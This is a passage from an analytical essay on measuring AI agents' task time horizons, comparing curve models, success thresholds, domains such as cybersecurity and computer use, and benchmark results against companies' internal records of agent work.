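The logistic curve fitted to an agent's runs gives a horizon for any success probability p. At a length d doublings below the 50% horizon, the agent's log-odds of success are s × d, where s is the slope. We can set this equal to the log-odds of p and solve for d, which gives:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−L/s), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so L is ln 4, or 1.386. With the typical slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so L is 4.595 and the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about 1/200 as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of just under five minutes.

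The slope matters much more at strict thresholds. With a slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon is 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is almost 2,900 times shorter. The same agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 20 seconds.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* uses the same kind of extrapolation to estimate that a model with a 50% horizon of about an hour has a 99% horizon of under a minute. It argues that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, but concedes that no single figure is right for all work.

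### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. These are minutes of human working time, not minutes on the agent's clock. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took the idea from survival analysis, where a constant failure rate produces the same exponential decline as radioactive decay:

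p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent with a one-day horizon can't reach a two-day horizon just by working a second day.

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The steps can differ in length. In this model, an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it consists of six ten-minute steps or one 20-minute step followed by forty one-minute steps. If the model is right, agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, because a mistake they could recover from would not end the attempt.

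Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly one half. The 99% horizon is 1/69 as long. Ord also calculated that if all the horizons doubled every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about two years after and the 99% horizon about four years after.

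The model fits METR's original data fairly well. Ord drew exponential curves over the results of six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered his curve the more plausible starting point because it has one adjustable number per agent, while METR's has two. He called this only suggestive and recommended a formal statistical comparison.

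In the figures Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. The difference is well within measurement error.

### Tests of the constant failure rate

A constant failure rate fitted the human results less well. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak baseliners would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

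Differences between tasks can have the same effect on an agent's results. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It passes 73% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, we would expect it to pass 28% of the four-hour tasks and less than 1% of the 16-hour tasks. It actually passes 45% and 25%, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

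Hamilton tested the assumption with the Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the failure rate changes during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When k is below 1, failure becomes less likely the further an agent gets. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower failure rates overall, but k had no clear relationship with a model's capability. He cautioned that he was estimating two related numbers from limited data, especially for weak models that fail most tasks.

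This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% horizon. He therefore expected its k to be close to the human value, but it was similar to other models'.

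The table shows how many times shorter each stricter horizon is than the 50% horizon under the three curves. The logistic curve uses a slope of 0.6, and the Weibull curve uses a k of 0.6.

| Success threshold | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 13 | 23 |
| 95% | 14 | 30 | 77 |
| 99% | 69 | 202 | 1,160 |

The logistic and Weibull curves give similar horizons at 80% success, but their horizons at 99% differ almost sixfold. The size of this gap depends on the fitted values, and Ord puts it at twentyfold. Hamilton found that the two curves gave almost the same horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but that the horizons differed by a factor of 10 to 100 at very high success rates. Since both curves fit METR's data about equally well, Ord calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

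A k below 1 could mean that agents become more reliable as they work, but it could also come from differences between tasks. GPT-5's results suggest that these differences explain much of it. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each run of every two-hour task, six runs would all pass or all fail on only about 3% of tasks, but METR reports that the outcome never varied on about two thirds. METR's pass-or-fail scores cannot separate the two explanations, but testers could do it by recording when in a run each fatal mistake happened.

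### Measured 80% horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. This ratio fits a logistic curve with a typical slope better than it fits the half-life model. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, a difference well within the margin of error.

The gap has varied more among later models, as METR's published readings show.

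| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1, corrected | at least 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5's advantage was mainly on longer tasks. The curve fitting probably caused part of the difference. A regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made every curve too flat, which generally lowered 80% horizons.

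Failures on very easy tasks also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Errors in the listed task lengths widen the gap further, because they tend to lower 80% horizons. Failing a long task wrongly listed as short lowers the estimate more than passing a short task wrongly listed as long raises it. Barry's rough correction for these errors brings Opus 4.6's two horizons closer together.

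| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5 |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |

All four ratios are within the range Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. The correction is uncertain, but it suggests that Opus 4.6 was not unusually unreliable for its 50% horizon.

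The similar doubling times, 204 and 207 days, are weaker evidence than they appear, because METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers. If the curve's slope stays the same, both horizons must grow at the same rate, so the close match mainly shows that the slope had not changed much over the years. Kwa acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent improves on tasks it passes only 20% of the time, because those extra successes flatten the curve. The match is also not evidence about other kinds of work, and Naam reports much slower growth at 80% success on real tasks inside OpenAI than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

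### A dispute over what 80% should mean

Moss argued that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. His re-analysis gives each task its own difficulty, so the horizon can be defined either as the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or as the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second horizon is much shorter because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than a few very easy ones can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

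Moss is right that success on a randomly chosen task matters more to someone deciding what to delegate, as GPT-5's results show. If an agent always fails more than a fifth of the tasks at a given length, its average success rate at that length is below 80%, however reliable it is on the rest.

But Kwa pointed out in reply that METR does not use the first definition. METR fits its curve to all the runs at each task length, so hard tasks already lower the curve. Moss accepted that he had been wrong about this but doubted that METR's figure matched his second definition either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using randomly chosen tasks, and found 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's.

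The statistician thought the two models disagreed mainly because of tasks that nobody had timed. Moss treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. The other model calculated horizons from timed tasks only. Untimed tasks seem likely to explain at least part of the disagreement, since estimated times are much less accurate than measured ones. The disagreement leaves the 80% horizon uncertain by a large factor, even though that horizon is well below the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

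### Marcus's case for a stricter threshold

Some commentators worried that Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart. Marcus replied that there was still headroom at 80% success and even more at 95%. He accepted that the model could solve basically all of METR's tasks at 50%, but called that threshold arbitrary. He sees unreliability as the central problem with generative AI, and thinks a chart based on only 50% success does not address it at all.

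Marcus is right that no one can safely leave 16-hour tasks to an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, and at the same slope its 95% horizon would be about half an hour. But as the 50% horizon grows, reliability on tasks of a fixed length also rises, as long as the slope does not fall. At a slope of 0.6, an agent whose 50% horizon rises from two hours to 16 goes from 50% to 86% success on two-hour tasks.

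A stricter threshold also provides only limited headroom. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 2.4 doublings below 16 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best model's 80% horizon would reach 16 hours in about eight and a half months. A 95% threshold would provide about five doublings, or a year and a half. The suite would still have only five tasks of 16 hours or more when the stricter horizon reached that length.

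### What a 99% horizon would require

Marcus also observed that data are missing at 95% and 99% success. METR has not published horizons at these levels because its task suite cannot support them. In METR's list of limitations, Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total.

The number of tasks has to be large because failures are rare. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of 300 tasks, with a 5% chance of failing none. With only 30 tasks, it would have a 74% chance of passing them all, in which case testers could not tell it from an agent that never fails. Even with 300 tasks, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. At a slope of 0.6, an error that size would make the estimated horizon too short by a factor of 1.7 or too long by a factor of 2.7.

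The tasks also have to be diverse, or testers may miss the kind of task the agent would fail in actual use. Three hundred variants of one programming exercise could give a precise success rate for that exercise without measuring how often the agent fails on anything else.

For current models, most of these tasks would have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and time reliably. If the best 99% horizon eventually reached 16 hours, testers would need 300 tasks of about that length. Building and timing them would cost $6 million at the earlier estimate of $1,250 per hour of task length, compared with $200,000 for ten tasks.

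Faulty tasks are an even greater obstacle. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scoring program, a perfect agent scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. Kwa therefore says the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%. The table shows the effect of smaller shares, assuming a slope of 0.6 and that faulty tasks can't be passed.

| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the sound tasks to score 99% | Effect on the 99% horizon |
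|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | none |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.2 times shorter |
| 0.9% | 99.9% | 14 times shorter |
| 1% | 100% | zero |

The same 1% of impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon by only about 6% and the 50% horizon by about 2%. METR removed or redefined about a third of the tasks when it revised its original suite, which suggests that the stricter standard would be difficult to meet, although some of those tasks had faults that made them too easy rather than impossible.

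People would also do badly at the 99% threshold. METR's baseliners passed 95% of the SWAA questions, which take only seconds, so the same method would give them no horizon worth reporting. Some of their failures were presumably slips or misread questions. An agent's 99% horizon would depend just as heavily on such failures and on whether testers counted them.

The 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, so METR expects true horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Hamilton found that k has hardly changed as models improved, which supports this expectation because a constant k makes every horizon grow at the same rate. But he estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to test the curves at a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Without far more data, estimates of the current 99% horizon depend mostly on the choice of curve. The twentyfold gap between Ord's two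 equally good fits equals about 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

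## How the horizon differs between domains

The choice of tasks can change the horizon even more than the choice of success threshold. METR's cross-domain study of July 2025 compared nine domains, including software, contest mathematics, science questions, video understanding, self-driving and computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen as a person would. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), citing the study, reports that horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates. At a 50% success rate, the best software horizon in mid-2025 was about an hour and a half, so the corresponding horizon in computer use was only one or two minutes.

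### Horizons without timed people

METR had not timed people on most of these benchmarks, so it used whatever human data each one offered and filled the gaps with assumptions. Liu and colleagues object that this approach relies on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark and on strong assumptions about how its tasks are built. They argue that these assumptions are less likely to hold as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended.

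Some benchmarks also publish only an overall score, without the result on each task. A tester who knows the task lengths can still estimate a horizon by assuming a slope and finding the value of h that would produce the published score:

score = average over all tasks of 1 / (1 + exp(−s (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks, and took a median of about 112 seconds per task, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. If we treat every task as 112 seconds long and assume METR's typical slope of 0.6, a score of 40% implies a horizon of about 70 seconds. At a slope of 0.25, the cut-off that METR used to exclude benchmarks, the horizon would be 36 seconds.

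The assumed slope matters far more when the score is high. A score of 90% on the same tasks would imply a horizon of 24 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and almost 14 hours at a slope of 0.25. Overall scores therefore give a reasonable estimate of the horizon only when models pass roughly half the tasks.

Video and driving are harder to compare with software. For both, the obvious measure of human time is the length of the video or drive. But a ten-hour drive is much like ten one-hour drives, so METR's rule for software tasks would not count it as a ten-hour task. A long driving horizon would mainly show that the car rarely makes mistakes, which is important for driving but different from finishing ten hours of connected work. In an early version of METR's comparison, video and driving had horizons roughly similar to software, and only computer use was far behind. METR updated its conclusions when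 it added more domains.

### Cybersecurity

The UK's AISI has better data on how long humans take, but for a narrower set of tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's usual token limit. The slightly newer Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, so the horizons in cybersecurity and software do not seem far apart.

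In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate does not depend on a single release. But the estimated doubling time nearly halved in three months, which is a reason not to forecast far ahead from either figure.

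Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend. This can't be determined from its suite, because both models pass nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and there are few human timings for these six.

Independent researchers have also applied METR's method to offensive security. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) describes a pilot study with five datasets. One was a new set of very short tasks, so routine that experts hardly need to think about them. For 40 longer tasks from Cybench, the author used the first solvers' times, and for another dataset, the author estimated the times with help from AI.

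The pilot found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months. A follow-up post, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists the study's weaknesses. Few of the human times came from professionals, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, covered 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a limit of two million tokens.

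The two studies agree closely on how fast the horizon has grown recently but not on its length. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a six-minute horizon in mid-2025 would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026, when those two models were new. Lyptus's figure is eleven times higher. Most of that gap presumably comes from differences in how the studies chose tasks, obtained human times and ran the models. Even within cybersecurity, the horizon has a definite value only for a specified set of tasks.

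The horizon also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. In a study of offensive cybersecurity, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a gain equal to ten months of progress at the study's growth rate. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, mentions that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. If the model's results varied between attempts at the same task as much as those of METR's GPT-5 agent, retrying every failure under the original limit would raise success on tasks at the horizon from 50% to 58%. That would lengthen the horizon by about half if the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of task length.

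### Mathematics problems

Project Euler is a website that publishes problems requiring both a mathematical idea and a program to compute the answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* gives horizons based on 50 recent problems. The site records how long after publication each user submitted the right answer, which includes any delay before they started. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean of the five fastest times, assuming those people started soon after publication. This makes the human times short compared with METR's, which come from skilled people in general rather than the fastest solvers.

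The best 50% horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later. A line through the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days. Only three or four of the 50 problems take longer than the top models' horizons, so the highest values are imprecise.

The models rank differently on Project Euler than on METR's suite. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite, about twice the 5.7 hours reported for GPT-5.4, but its horizon on Project Euler was 3.4 hours, shorter than GPT-5.4's. This could be chance, since Opus 4.6's 90% interval on Project Euler runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. If the difference is real, no single conversion factor between mathematics and software could be right for both models.

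The horizon also depends on the program around the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 34 minutes when researchers gave it each problem directly, and 86 minutes inside an agent program built for Project Euler. The two setups differed in other ways, so the program may not account for the whole increase.

### Text-based work in many occupations

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Workers with relevant experience said how long examples of these tasks take and scored the answers of 41 models from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning that a manager could accept the answer without edits. Most tasks took people between one and ten hours.

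Success hardly fell as the tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, compared with 0.6 on METR's suite. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the standard for success changes the horizon enormously. The last column below is calculated from Mertens and colleagues' fitted curves for all models together.

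| Standard for the answer | Average success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | about 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

Task length predicts success too weakly here for a horizon to be a useful summary, so the first and last of these horizons can't be taken literally. The last is far shorter than any task in the study. METR's cut-off is a slope of 0.25 per doubling of task length, but the steepest of the 22 occupation groups, personal care and service, has a slope of only 0.12. In about half the groups, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero.

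Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their results differ from METR's. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in workers' reported times would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of work may matter more, because their tasks are open-ended while METR's usually have one right outcome.

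However, the slope is just as flat for computing and mathematical occupations as for the whole sample, which suggests that the design of the test also contributes. Each model received all the information it needed in a prompt and wrote one reply of up to 700 words. A software engineer's week involves running programs, finding faults and changing plans, so a test that reduces it to one written answer may leave out much of what makes long work difficult for an agent. Most replies were under 600 words, so the word limit was probably not the main problem.

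### Similar growth at different levels

METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains but different absolute horizons. If every domain had the same doubling time, these differences would matter less, because each would amount to a fixed delay. The hundredfold gap between computer use and software is 6.6 doublings, so computer use would trail software by about two years if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or almost four years if they doubled every seven months. Someone who knew the gap for a new domain could then use METR's software trend to predict progress in that domain.

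The measured growth rates are less uniform than this argument needs.

| Tasks and source | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive security since 2024, Lyptus in The Decoder | 5.7 months | 4 times |
| Narrow cyber tasks at 80% success, AISI | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| METR's software tasks at 80% success, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| Text-based work, Mertens and colleagues | 2.7 months | 22 times |
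| Project Euler, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* | 75 days | 29 times |

If two domains had equal horizons today, and one horizon grew at the fastest of these rates and the other at the slowest, one would be almost seven times as long as the other after a year. Some of the variation in rates must come from the different periods, models and success thresholds. But those differences would make it hard to show that the true rates are equal.

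Equal doubling times would not mean equal progress anyway. If a model's log-odds of success rise by the same amount on tasks of every length, then:

doublings per year = yearly rise in log-odds / slope

When the curve is flat, a small improvement therefore produces many doublings of the horizon. At METR's estimated rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, the horizon grows 17-fold in a year. With a slope of 0.6, success on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to 92%. On Mertens and colleagues' tasks, the horizon grows 22-fold in a year, but the same calculation gives a rise from 50% to only 59%. Although the doubling times are almost identical, a person who delegates tasks of a fixed length would notice a much larger improvement in the first case.

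Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate itself for this reason. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks lasting from five minutes to 24 hours, and the failure rate was on course to halve every two to three years. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, a limit the time horizon was supposed to avoid, but it does not exaggerate progress when task length has little effect on success.

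The domains with measured horizons are also unusual, because researchers can calculate a horizon only where tasks have human completion times and a clear pass mark. METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 produced ratings instead. Similar growth in software, cybersecurity and contest problems is good evidence that the software trend was not just a result of METR's choice of tasks, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can yet score this way.

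### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of longer computer-use tasks, shows directly how human time can mislead. Two annotators timed each task, and the researchers called it easy for people if it took less than half an hour. Only 11.1% of those tasks were also easy for agents. Another 44.4% were of medium difficulty and 44.4% were hard. (These are exactly one ninth, four ninths and four ninths, so the group may be small.)

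The time a task took people predicted how much effort agents put into it. Agents finished in an average of 150 steps or fewer on about a fifth of the tasks that were easy for people, and on none of those that took people more than two hours. Human time predicted success less well, because agents also had to recognise what was on the screen and respond as it changed. People do this so easily that it adds almost nothing to their time.

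The opposite error occurs when machines are good at something that takes people a long time. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. On a Project Euler problem, a person might spend half an hour finding the idea and two hours writing and debugging the program. For a model that writes the program almost at once, those two hours add very little difficulty. On problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, the text it generated per correct answer rose only 4.4-fold, on average, when human time rose tenfold.

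These distortions may be fairly constant within one kind of work, which is why human time predicts success well on METR's suite. But they can be enormous between kinds of work. The time horizon is therefore a family of scales, one for each collection of tasks. They all use units of human time, but the same length of time doesn't mean the same thing on each. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single figure for all these tasks would mostly reflect how many of each kind the tester included.

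An average would also be a poor guide to jobs that combine several kinds of work. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours in software and two minutes in computer use, with a slope of 0.6 in both. A two-hour task consists of 115 minutes of programming and five minutes of changing settings in an unfamiliar program. The agent has an 86% chance of completing the programming and a 31% chance of changing the settings, so if the two parts are independent, its chance of completing the whole task is about 27%. A longer software horizon could raise that to 31% at most.

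Robotics may need a different unit. Fithian sees a great opportunity to measure progress in robotics but doubts that human time is the best label for a task's difficulty. A person can pick up an unfamiliar object in a second or two, and that time is almost no help in judging how hard the movement is for a robot. Testers would have to find another property of a task that predicts when robots fail, then check it against robots' results, as Fithian did with human time on METR's suite.

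## How benchmark horizons compare with real work

Even within software, METR's tasks are simpler than much of the work engineers and researchers do for an employer. Kwa and colleagues warn that their suite differs systematically from real work. A program scores every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it can depend on value judgments. No one else is involved, so the agent never has to coordinate with colleagues or outguess a competitor. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, as it can in chess. The files and programs usually change only when the agent changes them, while a real project changes as other people work on it.

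Real work also depends on background that METR deliberately leaves out. A maintainer fixing a bug can guess its cause from past bugs in the same program, and knows whether the employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Lee adds that people at work sometimes have to find out what the task is, that goals may change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. He expects these complications to matter more in tasks that last weeks or months. If he is right, adding longer tasks of the same kind would extend METR's scale but make it a poorer guide to real work of the same length.

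### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

If messiness lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model, it shortens every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. For example, if messiness lowered the log-odds by 1.2 and the slope were 0.6 per doubling of task length, all horizons would be four times shorter. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon on the messy tasks about seven months later than on the clean ones.

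The analysis only compares tasks within the suite, so it cannot show whether real work follows the same trend. None of these tasks involves other people or a human judge, so even the messiest provide no evidence about the effect of either. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

They also read the records of failed runs by two older models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information. Both are common in real work, where an agent often has no test that would show it had stopped too soon.

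Witkin argues that METR should have used performance on the messiest half of its tasks as its main result, because those tasks are the most realistic. No model in the original study passed more than 30% of them. That figure is a useful warning, but it isn't adjusted for task length, so the success rate may be low partly because the messier tasks are longer. It is also out of date, since the best 50% horizon in the study was 110 minutes and METR's chart has since reached 16 hours. If the log-odds of success on the messy tasks rose by 0.6 with each doubling of the horizon, a 30% success rate would have risen to about 74%.

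Witkin also suspects that models had memorized some answers, an advantage they would not have on a company's private code. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could confirm 35 of the 46 task families METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. However, METR's March 2026 check, which left out the public tasks, suggests that the effect on the horizon is small for most models except Claude Opus 4.6.

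### Code that passes its tests

Code can pass its tests and still be something nobody would want to use. In August 2025, METR reported that agents performed substantially worse under holistic scoring, in which a person judges the result as a whole, than under automatic scoring. In a 2026 METR study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

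Such a high rejection rate could have a drastic effect on the time horizon. If reviewers reject a share r of the passing solutions at every task length, the agent's work is acceptable half the time only where its pass rate is:

0.5 / (1 − r)

When r is 40%, the agent has to pass 83% of the tasks to reach 50% success, which shortens a 16-hour horizon to two and a half hours at a slope of 0.6. It has no 50% horizon when r is 50%, because it would have to pass every task.

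That calculation is too harsh to apply directly to METR's chart. The rejection rate probably varies with task length, and a reviewer may reject a solution for a fault that takes five minutes to fix. People's work fails review too. One of the four contractors' solutions to problems in METR's own code needed correction. METR also timed people who only had to satisfy the scoring program. A stricter standard would lengthen their times, which would offset part of the fall in the agents' horizons.

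### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure success on work that their own staff give to agents. The tasks are real, but nobody controls which tasks the agents get or times a person doing the same ones.

OpenAI described its method in September 2026. A task is a piece of work that someone in its research organization, including infrastructure builders and project managers, gives to a coding agent. Task length is an estimate of how long the work would take a human. An AI classifier decides whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. OpenAI measures human help by counting interventions during the task. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

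According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI published an update on 18 November on the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI found that between March and October this share rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These seemingly low rates can be consistent with OpenAI's statement in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working on well-defined tasks under human direction. An agent can be useful on a long task with occasional help and still fail most such tasks alone.

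Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report published on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
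| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam says Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that the AI research process as a whole had not sped up significantly, and that people remained involved even as some parts became automated. Both findings are consistent with such a short horizon.

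### Naam's comparison

Naam compares these records with METR horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. He estimates OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after raising it to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real-world horizons more than a hundredfold.

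The table shows the horizons inferred from his ratios. The last row instead uses the longest 80% horizon METR has measured, 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 80% horizon | 16 min | 9 min |
| Inferred 80% horizon | about 8.8 hours | about 6.2 hours |
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio using METR's measurement | 12 | 21 |

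Using a measured horizon therefore cuts the gap by half or more. This comparison isn't entirely fair to Naam, because the companies' newer models should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview had in the spring. Growth from 3.1 to 8.8 hours takes one and a half doublings, or a little over five months at METR's latest rate, so the inferred figure for OpenAI roughly fits the trend. But a similar conversion predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, 1.8 times the measured value. An error of that size would reduce Naam's ratios to about 19 and 23.

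### Whose hours the records use

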